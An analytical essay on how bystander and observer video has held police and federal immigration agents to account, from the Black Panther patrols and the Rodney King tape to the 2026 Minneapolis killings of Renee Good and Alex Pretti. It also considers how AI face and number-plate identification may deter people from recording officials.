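# AI identification and citizen monitoring of the powerful: bystander recording, retaliation and concentration of power

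## How recording by citizens restrains officials, and where identification interferes

In bystander recording, someone who is neither an official nor the subject of the action records video or audio of officials at work. It is one form of bottom-up oversight, in which ordinary people monitor powerful people or bodies they have no official authority over. Camera phones have made the practice common, and a few recordings have had very large consequences, including the video of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd in 2020. Some people, called observers, go out specifically to watch and record officials in public, often as part of a network. Observers have followed federal immigration agents through American cities since 2025.

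Until recently, an officer who wanted to know who was filming had to ask, make an arrest, or trace the person's number plate. With AI, officers can identify an unknown person in seconds by comparing a face, number plate or other trace with many stored records. US immigration agents can do this on the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Once officials have a name, they can find an address and a travel record, and use them to put pressure on the person who filmed. Does this stop recording from restraining officials, or does it only make recording riskier for the people who do it?

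### A check that needs no office

Political scientists often classify checks on officials by their direction. In *Social Accountability*, the opening chapter of a book on Latin American democracies, Peruzzotti and Smulovitz (2006) start from a distinction drawn by the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell. Horizontal accountability runs between parts of the state, as when a court or an inspector checks a ministry. Vertical accountability runs from society to the state, and the usual example is an election. Peruzzotti and Smulovitz add a "nonelectoral yet vertical" kind, in which citizens' associations, movements and the media watch officials and expose wrongdoing. Bottom-up oversight is nearly the same idea, but it also includes passers-by who belong to no association.

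Elections are a poor tool for controlling a patrol officer. The officer is not on the ballot, and each voter has one vote, on a fixed date and with little information, to judge hundreds of decisions. Monitoring, as Peruzzotti and Smulovitz describe it, can be done whenever citizens need it and can target a single policy or official. Citizens need neither a majority nor a legal title to begin. But the sanctions are weak because they are "in most cases, not formal but symbolic." Exposure embarrasses an official, but only an employer or a court can impose dismissal or prison. Much of the force of bottom-up oversight therefore comes from pushing employers and courts to act when they would prefer not to.

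Courts and inspectors have powers that bystanders lack, but courts must wait for someone to bring a case with evidence, and inspectors can depend on the people they inspect for money and access. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Trump administration had cut hundreds of staff from oversight offices that Congress had required, including the ombudsman for immigration detention. Bystanders can keep recording after such cuts because they do not rely on government funding.

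Academics use the word sousveillance, from the French for "below" and "to watch", for turning the tools of surveillance on those in authority (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003, *Sousveillance*). In 2001 Steve Mann, an engineer who builds wearable computers, and his students wore cameras and screens into the shops and malls of a Canadian city to see how staff would react. Staff objected most in places with the most surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellery stores. They accepted a camera far more readily when the wearer seemed to be under orders to wear it. This suggests that the person's freedom to choose to film was a large part of what provoked the objection. But these were staged performances involving shop staff, so they reveal little about how an armed police officer behaves.

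### Who holds the camera

In *Beyond Body Cameras*, the legal scholar Simonson (2016) gives several reasons why bystanders' phones are not redundant now that many police officers wear cameras. The first is that officers control when their own cameras record. The US Department of Justice found in 2014 that officers in Albuquerque often failed to record incidents, even ones they had started, and gave unconvincing explanations afterwards. A report on New Orleans from the same year found that officers had left their cameras off in two-thirds of the events in which they used force.

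Police can also withhold footage. Police in Oakland showed one video of a fatal incident at an invitation-only screening but refused to publish it. Chicago's police held back footage of an officer shooting Laquan McDonald until they lost in court in November 2015. The camera's direction also affects how viewers judge what they see. In experiments with filmed interrogations that Simonson describes, viewers were more likely to think the police coercive when the camera faced the police, and more likely to judge a confession voluntary when it faced the suspect. A body camera faces away from the officer who wears it. Bystanders have their own slant, as Simonson concedes, and often none are present.

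The killing of Alex Pretti, a US citizen whom Border Patrol agents shot in Minneapolis on January 24, 2026, shows that body-camera and bystander video can agree on the facts and still differ greatly as checks on officials. The administration first described Pretti as an attacker. According to NPR's *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti’s death* (2026), the agency's own preliminary assessment, based partly on body-camera footage, did not mention him attacking officers or threatening them with a weapon, and it fitted the bystander videos better than the administration's account. So the agents' cameras had apparently recorded much the same event. But Reuters' *Trump officials turn over withheld evidence in Renee Good, Alex Pretti killings* (2026) reports that the local prosecutor did not get the agents' video until July, after six months of talks, disputes over jurisdiction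 and a lawsuit. The public had bystander video within days, since the people who made it did not need the agency's permission to release it.

### From a recording to a consequence

An invented incident shows how a recording comes to matter. Two officers stop a bicycle courier one evening. One of them pulls him to the ground and hits him, and will later write that the courier swung a lock at him. A woman named Ana, leaving the pharmacy opposite, films for ninety seconds.

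Ana first has to be there, and she would not be there at three in the morning or inside a police van. Observer networks exist largely to address this problem. Their members arrange to be present, so recording doesn't depend on a passer-by happening to be there.

She then has to start filming and keep filming. She may freeze, or start too late to catch the first blow, which leaves room for argument about what happened before the recording began. An officer may order her to stop. Simonson describes resistance ranging from routine requests like this to arrests for interference. An officer who notices the phone may stop hitting the courier before anyone has watched the video, but only as long as the officer expects the later steps to follow.

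Next Ana has to keep the file. An officer can seize the phone, the phone can break, or she can lose her nerve on the way home and delete the video. Uploading it straight away removes most of these dangers.

Someone besides Ana then has to see the recording. She can post it, give it to a reporter or pass it to the courier's lawyer. But she may be too frightened to do any of that, or nobody may watch what she posts.

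Viewers also have to believe the recording. The police department may reply that the clip leaves out the lock, and strangers may call it an AI fake. Provenance helps, meaning verifiable information on where, when and how someone made a recording and whether anyone altered it. It also helps if a witness will publicly explain what she saw, as the teenager who filmed Floyd's killing did at the officer's trial. But that witness has to give her name, so anonymity can't solve the whole problem.

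Last, an institution such as a review board, prosecutor, judge or employer has to act. This can take more than one attempt, even when the recording is famous. George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, which Mann and colleagues call probably the best-known example, caused an uproar that led to a state trial, but the trial ended in 1992 without a conviction. The following year a federal jury convicted two of the officers of violating King's civil rights. Ordinary cases may offer better evidence that institutions can act on recordings. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against the city's police, reported in 2015 that it was upholding more of them, "due, at least in some part, to the increasing availability of video".

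A failure late in this sequence leaves evidence, such as a video that people watched and a prosecutor's decision not to charge, but a failure at the start leaves none. If Ana keeps her phone in her pocket, nothing contradicts the officer's report about the lock, and nobody can count the recording she did not make.

### Where identification enters

Identification can deter Ana before she films. If she has heard that officers photograph people who record them and later turn up at their homes, she may decide to stay out of the courier's trouble. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear its consequences. It can happen even if the officers identify no one that evening, as long as Ana thinks they could. The legal scholar Jon Penney, whose book is the basis of Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, names surveillance, personalization,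 uncertainty and authority as the mechanisms that strengthen such effects, and holds that they add up. All four are present when an armed officer addresses a stranger by name and leaves her to guess which list she is now on. However, the essay warns about whole societies and does not measure how many people stop filming.

Individual cases do exist. For *ICE denies having a protester database*, NPR reporter Joffe-Block (2026) spoke to Xenia Pantos, a Maine therapist who had stopped for a few minutes on the drive to work to watch immigration agents.

 

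Hours later a man who said he was calling from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told Pantos's spouse that people who did such things were going on a domestic terrorist watch list. Pantos felt too scared to observe again. The car was registered to the spouse, so the caller may have needed only its number plate.

Identification also exposes Ana to later retaliation, meaning a penalty or threat imposed on someone because they recorded, criticised or protested. An officer who does not know her name can retaliate only on the spot, in front of other witnesses. If officials know her name, a different agency can penalise her weeks later, with nothing visible to connect the penalty to the video. Lawyers for US observers allege this pattern. Campaign Legal Center's *Defending Constitutional Observers Against Federal Retaliation* (2026) lists drives to observers' homes and the loss of Global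 Entry, a scheme for faster border crossing. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) asserts that agents in Maine routinely collected images of faces and plates. These are claims by one side in pending cases. Posting under a pseudonym may not protect an observer. NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) mentions an administrative subpoena seeking the identity of a Californian who ran an Instagram account tracking immigration agents.

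Once copies of Ana's video are circulating, punishing her cannot undo that, but it can still make her unwilling to testify and deter her neighbours from recording next time.

The remaining danger is that the footage can be used to identify the people in it. Ana's ninety-second video shows the courier, a friend of his, several onlookers and another person filming. Anyone with the video and a gallery (the stored, named images that a system compares with an unknown face) can try to name them all. Even if Ana kept her own name out of it, she may have exposed everyone she filmed. Mann and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2003, writing that universal watching might ultimately serve the existing power structure by spreading monitoring and data collection everywhere. Face search is one way this could happen, because the more citizens film and publish, the more material there is to search. It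 also gives people near a camera a reason to want it switched off.

### Why officials want names

Some of the reasons for identifying people are good. A man who throws a bottle at an officer and runs back into a crowd is a suspect, and comparing his face with stored images is one way to find him. The same goes for someone who sends an officer a death threat. DHS told Joffe-Block that it monitors, investigates and refers "all threats, assaults and obstruction of our officers". Markwayne Mullin, the DHS secretary, said the department had used facial recognition on people outside Delaney Hall, a detention centre in New Jersey where police had arrested dozens of people, some accused of assaulting federal officers.

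An honest investigator looking into the officer who hit the courier would want Ana's name too, because she is the best witness. A ban on all identification would protect the bottle-thrower and could make the courier lose his case.

The dispute is mostly about who counts as a suspect. Todd Lyons, then acting director of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), wrote to members of Congress in April 2026 that the agency kept no database of protesters. He also wrote that it collected information on people it reasonably believed to be involved in, or directly supporting, possible violations of federal law, and that it kept this information even if it never arrested them. That group might be narrow, but DHS officials have also asserted, as Joffe-Block notes, that recording agents and posting the videos is "doxxing" and a threat to the agents' safety. On that reading, Ana becomes a suspect as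 soon as she uploads her video, and the argument for finding violent people also applies to her. None of these statements gives a figure for how many assaults or threats the searches helped to solve, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

### Disabled, or only costlier

One good recording of an incident is enough, so the effect of fear depends heavily on how many people are watching. If each of *n* witnesses films with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them films is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose fear of identification cuts *p* from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. With ten witnesses, the chance of a recording falls from 99.9 per cent to about 65 per cent. With two witnesses, it falls from 75 per cent to 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how, under the same fear, most incidents in a busy square could still be recorded while most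 on a side street would not.

The formula probably overestimates the chance that someone in a crowd will record, because witnesses do not decide independently. If all ten have heard about the same neighbour and the same phone call, they may all decide not to record. However, observers who train and go out in groups may record when a lone shopper would be too afraid to, and they could remain willing to accept being identified.

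## From police patrols to phone cameras, 1966 to 2013

Volunteers followed police officers around American cities well before video cameras were portable. Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded the Black Panther Party for Self-Defense in Oakland, California, in October 1966, and its first tactic was to observe the police in black neighbourhoods. Seale recalls in *Community control of police was on the Berkeley ballot in 1969* that members carried law books, tape recorders and loaded guns, and recited the law to officers who told them they had no right to watch. Carrying loaded guns openly was legal in California at the time, according to the history site History Matters. Newton hoped that officers would behave better if the people watching them were armed.

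A Los Angeles group had started four months earlier, in the aftermath of the 1965 Watts riot. The Online Archive of California's *Ron Wilkins Los Angeles Community Alert Patrol Collection* describes the Community Alert Patrol as the first American volunteer group to "police the police". Its members drove around the city, kept in touch by radio and wrote nightly reports on what officers did. The patrol lasted about a year. *To Observe and Protect*, by its former head, Wilkins (2020), claims that the Panthers modelled their patrols on those in Los Angeles. Wilkins has a stake in that claim, but the dates are consistent with it.

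In April 1967 Don Mulford, a Republican in the California assembly, responded to the Oakland patrols with a bill against carrying loaded guns in public without a permit. Armed Panthers protested at the state capitol in May, which made them nationally famous, and Governor Ronald Reagan signed the bill in July. Under the Mulford Act people could still watch the police, but the Panthers could no longer carry loaded guns to protect themselves while they did so, and the armed patrols ended. Nobody measured whether the patrols had restrained officers, and if they had, the guns may have had more effect than the watching.

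Police did not oppose every citizen patrol. Marx and Archer (1976), in *Community Police Patrols and Vigilantism*, gathered information on 28 groups active around 1970, most set up to deal with crime or riots. Some groups thought the police were good people with too few resources, while others saw the police as one of the dangers. Police tolerated a few of the hostile groups because their members could calm a disturbance better than officers could, but tried to suppress others, including the one in Oakland. The 28 groups were not a representative sample, and the study relied partly on what police said about them.

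Berkeley Copwatch, the best known of the later groups, carried no guns. According to Provenzano's *Berkeley Copwatch*, three young women, Andrea Prichett, Susanne Pegas and Danielle Storer, founded it in 1990 amid clashes between the police and homeless people in a city park. Prichett had come across the idea of watching the police on a trip to South Africa and had hardly heard of the Panthers, who had patrolled the same streets. Provenzano still sees the group as drawing on the Panthers' legacy. The founders committed themselves to non-violence and taught residents their rights. They expected officers to break the law less often if they knew residents were watching and would hold them to account.

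Similar groups in other cities later worked out routines for this. Many sent out at least four people with two cameras, one to film the officers and the other to film the person filming them, in case that person was arrested or assaulted. But the theory depended on someone acting on what the observers saw, and Provenzano complains that Berkeley's police review board came to do so only rarely.

### The Holliday tape

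George Holliday, who belonged to no such group, made the most famous recording of the period. Shortly before one in the morning on March 3, 1991, Rodney King, a 25-year-old black motorist, stopped his car in Los Angeles after a high-speed chase. Officers told him to lie flat, but he got down on his hands and knees. Sergeant Stacey Koon fired an electric stun gun at him twice. Holliday was filming from his balcony by the time King got up again.

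In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, government lawyers Days, Patrick and colleagues later described the tape second by second for the US Supreme Court. In their account, King gets up to try to escape and charges toward Officer Laurence Powell, who hits him with a baton. Powell and another officer keep hitting him as he tries to get up, and at about the 43rd second a blow breaks his leg. At the 55th second he rolls onto his stomach and lies there. The officers step back for about ten seconds, and Powell begins to reach for his handcuffs. Then Officer Theodore Briseno stamps on King, King writhes, and the baton blows start again. In its *Report of the Independent Commission* (1991), the Independent Commission on the Los Angeles Police Department counted 56 baton blows and six kicks.

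Powell's arrest report gave an unrecognisable account of the beating. Powell wrote that he and a colleague had struck King "several times in the arm and leg areas" to stop an attack. Koon's log recorded minor cuts to the face. Ten other Los Angeles officers had been present for at least part of the beating, but none gave their superiors a different account.

King's brother Paul went to the local police station the next day to complain. He told a sergeant that there was a video, and the sergeant suggested that he try to find it but never filled in a complaint form. Holliday phoned the same station that day without saying that he had a tape, and the desk officer asked him nothing about what he had seen. So Holliday took the tape to a local television station, KTLA, which showed it that evening.

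Within a month, the mayor set up the Independent Commission, usually known as the Christopher Commission after its chairman, Warren Christopher. The Commission doubted that the police would have investigated without the tape. It thought that even with an investigation, King's complaint might well have been ruled "not sustained", because investigators would not have treated his two passengers as independent witnesses. Nobody can verify this, but the Commission had read the files of more than 700 other complaints and knew how the department usually decided them.

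### One tape and two juries

Prosecutors charged Koon, Powell, Briseno and Officer Timothy Wind in state court with assault and excessive force. The trial moved to Simi Valley, 40 miles from Los Angeles, where the jury was mostly white, according to the ABA Journal's *April 29, 1992*. The prosecution treated the tape as if it needed no explanation. The chief prosecutor called it objective and impartial and said it "can't be rebutted."

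The defence also made the tape its main evidence. *Professional Vision*, by the anthropologist Goodwin (1994), describes how the defence lawyers and experts taught the jury to watch the tape. They began with a police academy rule that officers should increase force when a suspect is aggressive and reduce it when the suspect cooperates. An expert applied the rule to the footage and found ten separate uses of force, with a pause for assessment after each. When the lawyer pointed to a new blow, the expert agreed that it marked the end of a period of "de-escalation". A chart of the "tools" available to Koon put kicks on the same level as batons.

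Under this scheme, the justification for every blow depended on whether an officer could reasonably have seen King as aggressive just before it, so jurors spent their time examining King's movements on the ground. At one point on the tape, King seems to be getting into position for handcuffing, and an officer is reaching for the cuffs. Sergeant Charles Duke, the defence's expert on force, testified that King was starting to be aggressive even then, because one leg was beginning to bend and his buttocks had "started to rise". Asked about another moment, Duke was not concerned that someone had stepped on the back of King's neck. When the prosecutor asked him what King would have perceived, Duke replied that he had never been a suspect. Goodwin points out that a police officer can testify as an expert on what other officers see, while no equivalent expert can testify about being beaten.

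The defence also made still frames from the tape. At the start, while the picture is dark and out of focus, King briefly runs towards the officers. A defence lawyer had these frames cropped, enlarged and mounted in a row more than a metre long, then laid clear sheets over them with thick white lines around King's body. Jurors could study the charge for as long as they liked, though they would barely have noticed it on the video. Television stations had often cut those blurred seconds, so much of the public had never seen them.

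On April 29, 1992, the jury acquitted the officers on every count except one against Powell, on which it could not agree. One juror said the instructions required jurors to choose innocence if the evidence had two reasonable explanations. The defence therefore only had to show that its reading of the tape was reasonable. Several days of riots followed. The ABA Journal reports 54 deaths, while NBC Los Angeles' *1992 LA Riots Timeline* (2022) reports more than 60, and both put the property damage at $1 billion.

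A federal grand jury then indicted the same four men for violating King's civil rights, and this time the prosecution gave jurors its own interpretation of the tape. It argued that King's leg had jerked because muscles do that when a metal club hits them. It also pointed jurors to the officers who stood by, apparently relaxed, and to the slight build of Briseno, whom the others had sent in alone to handcuff a supposedly dangerous giant. In 1993 the jury convicted Powell and Koon and acquitted Briseno and Wind.

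Goodwin regards the prosecution's new approach as a key difference between the trials. It probably helped, but the second trial also had a different jury, a different charge and testimony from King, who had not testified at the first. The trials still show that the same footage could support opposite verdicts.

The sentencing guidelines called for at least 70 months in prison, but the judge sentenced both men to 30, partly because, in his view, King had provoked the first use of force. An appeals court ordered new sentences, but the Supreme Court's 1996 decision left trial judges more freedom in sentencing, and the 30-month sentences stood. Stewart (1996) discusses the decision in *One More Legacy of Rodney King*.

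### What the Commission found in the files

Police chief Daryl Gates called the beating an aberration. A tape of one night could not show whether he was right, so the Commission examined the department's records. About 1,800 officers had faced an allegation of excessive force or improper tactics between 1986 and 1990. More than 1,400 had only one or two, but 44 had six or more, and one had 16. The performance reviews of those 44 were generally very positive and often left out complaints that the department had upheld.

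Busy officers in violent districts may attract more complaints than others, so the counts alone do not prove misconduct. But the Commission's staff also read 182 days of messages that officers had typed to one another from their patrol cars. Most were routine, but in scores of them officers talked about beating suspects. After the King beating, someone in Powell and Wind's car had typed, "I haven't beaten anyone this bad in a long time." No one had checked these messages, although the department stored them where supervisors could have done so.

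The police department already had almost all the information the Commission used before Holliday filmed the beating. His tape added one incident to what the city knew, but the uproar over it led people who had legal authority and 60 lawyers to open the department's files. The Commission recommended limiting police chiefs to two five-year terms and said it was time to replace Gates. Voters approved the term limits in June 1992, and Gates retired that month, before any court had convicted anyone for the beating.

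### Phones in Oakland and London

Holliday happened to be awake and to own a video camera, but by 2009 many people carried a camera. In the early hours of New Year's Day 2009, Johannes Mehserle, an officer with the transit police in the San Francisco Bay Area, shot Oscar Grant in the back on a station platform in Oakland. Grant, a 22-year-old black man, was unarmed and lying face down. Passengers on a train filmed from several angles with phones and small cameras. One of them said an officer had tried to take her camera, but the train soon left with the witnesses on board, and their videos reached television stations within days.

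The videos clearly showed who had fired and how Grant was lying on the ground. Mehserle testified that he had meant to draw his stun gun, so the main question at trial was what he had intended. In 2010 a jury convicted him of involuntary manslaughter rather than murder, and the judge sentenced him to two years. The transit agency gained an independent police auditor and a citizen review board.

Three months after Grant's death, on April 1, 2009, Ian Tomlinson collapsed and died during protests at the G20 summit in London. He was a newspaper seller on his way home and had taken no part in the protests. In their first statement, the police said protesters had thrown missiles at the officers trying to help him, and did not mention any earlier contact with him. A pathologist attributed his death to a heart attack. On April 7, *The Guardian* published a video that a visiting American fund manager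 had shot on a pocket digital camera. It shows an officer hitting Tomlinson with a baton and shoving him to the ground from behind while Tomlinson has his hands in his pockets.

The video discredited the official account of Tomlinson's death. The officer, Simon Harwood, had covered his face and displayed no shoulder number, but he came forward after the video appeared. A second pathologist found that Tomlinson had died of internal bleeding. Prosecutors at first declined to bring charges because the medical experts disagreed, but they charged Harwood with manslaughter after an inquest jury decided in 2011 that the killing was unlawful. A jury acquitted him in 2012. The Metropolitan Police dismissed him that year, and in 2013 it apologised to the family and paid compensation.

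### Arrests for filming

In these years, an American police officer who objected to being filmed usually had to act on the spot. Officers could arrest the person filming for obstruction or disorderly conduct. In some states they could also use wiretap laws, which were written to prevent secret listening and made it a crime to record a conversation without everyone's consent. Dennis Flores began filming officers in New York in 1995, and police have arrested him more than 70 times. After officers attacked him in 2002, he won a $270,000 settlement and used it to found a group that films the police.

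Some people who recorded the police faced charges only later. In March 2010 a plain-clothes state trooper in Maryland drew a gun while stopping Anthony Graber, a speeding motorcyclist whose helmet camera was running. After Graber put the video on YouTube, police searched his parents' home, seized computers and charged him under the state's wiretap law. He faced up to 16 years in prison. A judge threw out the wiretap charges that September. Police could find Graber without a face search because they had taken his name at the roadside. A bystander filming from the pavement would have been much harder to trace.

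Arrests like these often backfired. Charges tended to collapse, and the people who had filmed could then sue the officers for violating their rights. The arrest gave them something definite to challenge, with a date, a charge and a named officer. Their lawsuits forced judges to decide whether there was a right to record. Between 1995 and 2012, federal appeals courts recognised one in *Fordyce v. City of Seattle*, *Smith v. City of Cumming*, *Glik v. Cunniffe* and *ACLU v. Alvarez*, though *Alvarez* began with a fear of prosecution rather than an arrest.

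### What people expected of cameras everywhere

The prosecutor in Simi Valley had expected video to settle arguments about what happened, but the jury proved him wrong within weeks. Some commentators worried instead that viewers would become too sure of what they had seen. Days after the acquittals, one expert told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that constant repetition could turn footage into an icon and make another interpretation hard to imagine. Others hoped for a broader shift in power. The writer David Brin argued in 1998 that citizens should be able to watch the authorities as freely as the authorities watched them, and the legal scholar Seth Kreimer argued in 2011 that recording by everyone could improve public debate and accountability.

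Copwatch's narrower expectation, that officers would use less force if they knew someone might be filming, was easier to test than such broad hopes. But the US government had no reliable count of the people police killed, let alone those they beat, so no one could tell whether violence fell as camera phones spread. Comparing filmed incidents with unfilmed ones would not have settled the question either, because a long or noisy struggle is more likely to draw a crowd with phones.

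Researchers could avoid that problem by choosing at random when a camera would be present. In 2012 the police department of Rialto, California, began a year-long experiment that randomly assigned the shifts on which officers wore cameras. Officers used force about half as often on the shifts with cameras. The numbers were small, and the department controlled the footage. Researchers could not randomly assign bystanders to shifts in the same way.

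## What recordings changed, from Eric Garner to Alex Pretti

Most of the evidence on what bystanders' recordings achieve comes from individual cases. A recording can correct a false official account, move public opinion, help punish an individual or change an institution, but it may do only one of these. In the best-known American cases since 2014, bystanders' videos discredited official accounts within days. Convictions followed much less often, and few lasting institutional changes can be traced to a single video.

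### Three filmed killings, 2014 to 2020

On July 17, 2014, police officers in Staten Island, New York, tried to arrest Eric Garner, a 43-year-old black man they suspected of selling untaxed cigarettes. His friend Ramsey Orta filmed the arrest on a phone. Police first said that Garner had suffered a heart attack during the arrest, and an internal report from that day did not mention a chokehold. Orta's video shows Officer Daniel Pantaleo pulling Garner down with an arm around his neck, and Garner saying eleven times that he can't breathe. The police department had banned chokeholds in 1993. The city's medical examiner found that compression of the neck and chest caused Garner's death and ruled it a homicide.

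A grand jury declined to indict Pantaleo that December. The city paid Garner's family $5.9 million in 2015. In July 2019, the US Department of Justice also declined to bring charges, because it could not prove that Pantaleo had broken the law wilfully. As with the shooting of Oscar Grant, the video showed what the officer did but left his intent open to dispute. The police department dismissed Pantaleo in August 2019, five years after millions of people watched the video of the arrest.

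The video of Walter Scott's death led to charges far sooner. On April 4, 2015, Officer Michael Slager stopped Scott, a 50-year-old black man, over a brake light in North Charleston, South Carolina, and Scott ran. The police department first said that Scott had gained control of Slager's Taser in a struggle over it and tried to use it on him. Feidin Santana, a barber on his way to work, had filmed the end of the encounter. His video shows Scott running away as Slager fires eight shots at him from behind. Slager later drops an object beside the body.

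*The New York Times* published the video on April 7, and the state charged Slager with murder the same day. State investigators said they already had doubts because Scott had several wounds in his back. The state might have charged Slager without the video, though probably not within three days. Even with the video, the jury in the state trial could not agree on a verdict. Slager pleaded guilty in 2017 to a federal charge of violating Scott's civil rights, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

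After George Floyd died on May 25, 2020, Minneapolis police headed their first statement "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction." They wrote that Floyd had resisted officers and then seemed to be in medical distress, but did not mention how officers had restrained him. Darnella Frazier, 17, had filmed from the sidewalk and posted her video on Facebook that night. It shows Officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on Floyd's neck while Floyd begs for air and onlookers plead with the officers. Prosecutors later said the restraint lasted nine minutes and 29 seconds.

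The city fired Chauvin and three colleagues the next day, and prosecutors charged him that week. In April 2021 a jury convicted him of murder, and a judge later sentenced him to 22 and a half years. The other three officers also went to prison. Frazier's video was one part of the prosecution's case, which also included body-camera footage, medical experts and testimony from Chauvin's own police chief. But the department already had the body-camera footage when it described the death as a medical incident. The public did not see that footage until the summer, so without Frazier's video the department's first statement might have stood for weeks.

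### Minneapolis in January 2026

Federal agents killed two US citizens in the same city within 17 days in January 2026. The agents were there for an immigration operation that brought about 3,000 federal officers to the area at its peak, according to Newsweek's *Race against clock to serve ice agent in Renée good killing* (2026).

Jonathan Ross, an ICE agent, shot Renee Good, 37, in her car on January 7. President Trump posted that she had "violently, willfully, and viciously" run over the officer, and DHS said she had been trying to kill officers with the car. Lybrand's *DHS said a woman attempted to run over ICE officers* compared these statements with four videos and found that the footage showed "nuance". ABC News' *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (2026) describes what bystanders filmed. Good is in the driver's seat, honking, when masked officers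 order her out. She starts to pull forward, and an officer in front of the car fires at the windshield. He then fires twice more from about an arm's length away, beside the open driver's-side window.

People who studied the footage still disagreed about it. According to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, *The New York Times* found "no indication" that Good's car had run Ross over and judged that he had put himself in a dangerous position. A video analyst writing in Quillette (2026) objected that people had treated each early clip as decisive when even together they left gaps. In one blurry clip, filmed from about 200 feet away, the car appears to push Ross slightly. So the videos refute the president's claim more clearly than they refute self-defence. A court would have to judge each shot separately, and the last two, fired from beside the car, look hardest to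 justify. DHS still maintains that Good "weaponized her vehicle".

The footage of Alex Pretti's death on January 24 is much less open to dispute. Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, said that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and attacked them, and called his actions domestic terrorism. Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, called him a "would-be-assassin", as NPR reported. PolitiFact checked Noem's claims against videos that six news organisations had analysed. In the footage, Pretti stands between an officer and two civilians, holding a phone in his right hand, when the officer uses pepper spray. Several agents then tackle him. During a scuffle of about 30 seconds they find a pistol on him, according to an Associated Press review that Fortune (2026) published, but none of the footage appears to show it in his hand. They shoot him in the back while he is pinned face down.

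Pretti was filming when the officers sprayed him, according to WUTC's *Videos refute DHS account of fatal shooting in Minneapolis* (2026). A report by House Oversight Democrats adds that he had been recording agents who had pushed a woman in the street. No evidence has shown that the officers attacked him because of the phone. The videos other people made from several angles showed what happened to him more clearly than his own recording could have.

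The official account weakened quickly. Within two days, leaders of law enforcement organisations had expressed alarm, and experts on the use of force were saying that the footage contradicted the government (Mustian and Biesecker, 2026, *Videos of deadly Minneapolis shooting of Alex Pretti contradict Trump administration statements*). A day later, Miller said officials were examining whether agents had followed protocol. By contrast, when an immigration agent shot and killed Ruben Ray Martinez, a 23-year-old US citizen, in Texas in March 2025, the public did not learn that a federal agent was responsible until a later Newsweek investigation. Both Minneapolis killings took place in front of people with phones, so the agents' involvement could not be kept from the public in the same way.

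### Known facts and no trial

Prosecutors had charged nobody for killing Renee Good or Alex Pretti in Minneapolis by late October 2026, and no charge had become public by early December. MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* names the men who shot him as Jesus Ochoa, a Border Patrol agent, and Raymundo Gutierrez, a Customs and Border Protection officer. Ross, who killed Good, had moved to another state and was still working for ICE in April, according to *ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good Is Back On Duty* (Edwards, 2026).

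The obstacle is access to the rest of the evidence. In July the federal government began giving Minnesota's investigators body-camera video and other material, but it soon stopped. According to a court filing by Mary Moriarty, the county's chief prosecutor, federal prosecutors told her on September 10 that the pause was indefinite "in light of challenges with D.C." ABC News reported that by October the state still lacked the officers' phones, recordings of important interviews and the clothes Good had been wearing. The Justice Department argues that its rules allow it to refuse such requests. The administration has also suggested that state prosecutors have no jurisdiction over federal officers.

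A bystander's video cannot replace this material. It can show where Ross was standing, but not what he told investigators an hour later or wrote on his phone. A prosecutor who has to prove what an officer believed needs that kind of evidence, and the officer's employer holds it. *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the decision on charges also became an issue in the election for Moriarty's job. Her successor may have to make that decision.

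Good's family filed two civil lawsuits on October 1, according to Wild and Riess (2026) in *Family of Renee Good sues US government and Trump officials*. One seeks to hold Ross personally liable and names six current or former officials. In early December, the family was still serving court papers on the defendants in that case. Court records did not yet show that Ross had received them, and the family had until December 30 to deliver them unless the judge extended the deadline.

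"The videos are pretty clear," Pretti's father told MPR News in August. "But we want justice." In October, Pretti's parents said federal officials had told them nothing of substance in nine months, according to the Associated Press' *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* (2026). They accuse the Justice Department of breaking a federal law on victims' rights, CNN reported in *Alex Pretti’s family say they have no answers* (2026).

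Federal prosecutors did act over another shooting by an immigration officer in Minneapolis in January, in which ICE officer Christian Castro fired through the closed door of a house and wounded a Venezuelan man. Castro claimed that two men had assaulted him with a broom and a shovel, but video contradicts him, according to *ICE agent indictment includes new details of shooting that wounded Venezuelan man* (MPR News, 2026). The Justice Department charged him with lying about the shooting, which *ICE officer faces federal charges for lying over shooting of Venezuelan immigrant* (Lucas and Bustillo, 2026) describes as a rare attempt to hold an immigration officer to account. He pleaded not guilty in September (Johnson, 2026, *ICE agent pleads not guilty to federal charges in Minneapolis shooting*). For a charge like this, prosecutors need to prove that an officer knowingly said something false,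 but not that he had no reason to be afraid, so video may be more useful here than in a murder case.

### How rarely officers face charges

American police officers rarely go on trial for killing someone, though famous cases can suggest otherwise. The best figures come from Philip Stinson, a criminologist and former police officer at Bowling Green State University, who has tracked arrests of officers since 2005 through news reports and court records. By April 2021 he had counted 140 state and local officers charged with murder or manslaughter over on-duty shootings. Courts had convicted 44 of them, most of a lesser offence and only seven of murder, and some cases were still open. On average, between eight and nine officers were charged each year and fewer than three were convicted. Police shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year, according to a *Washington Post* count that began in 2015.

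Stinson's count of shootings excludes deaths by restraint, such as those of Garner and Floyd. It also excludes federal agents, so a charge against Ross would not appear in it.

Charges have become more common. *Thousands dead, few prosecuted* (Kindy and Kelly, 2015), a *Washington Post* investigation that drew on Stinson's work, found 54 officers charged over fatal shootings in the decade from 2005. Subtracting those from the 140 leaves about 86 in the next six years, so the yearly rate rose from about five to about 14. Prosecutors had used video in about a third of the earlier cases. Phones may have contributed to the increase, but police body cameras and protests against police violence also spread in those years, and several large cities elected prosecutors who had promised to charge more officers. Even at the higher rate, about one or two fatal shootings in every hundred led to a charge.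 Many of the others were probably lawful, since some of the people killed were shooting at officers or someone else, so the right rate is unknown.

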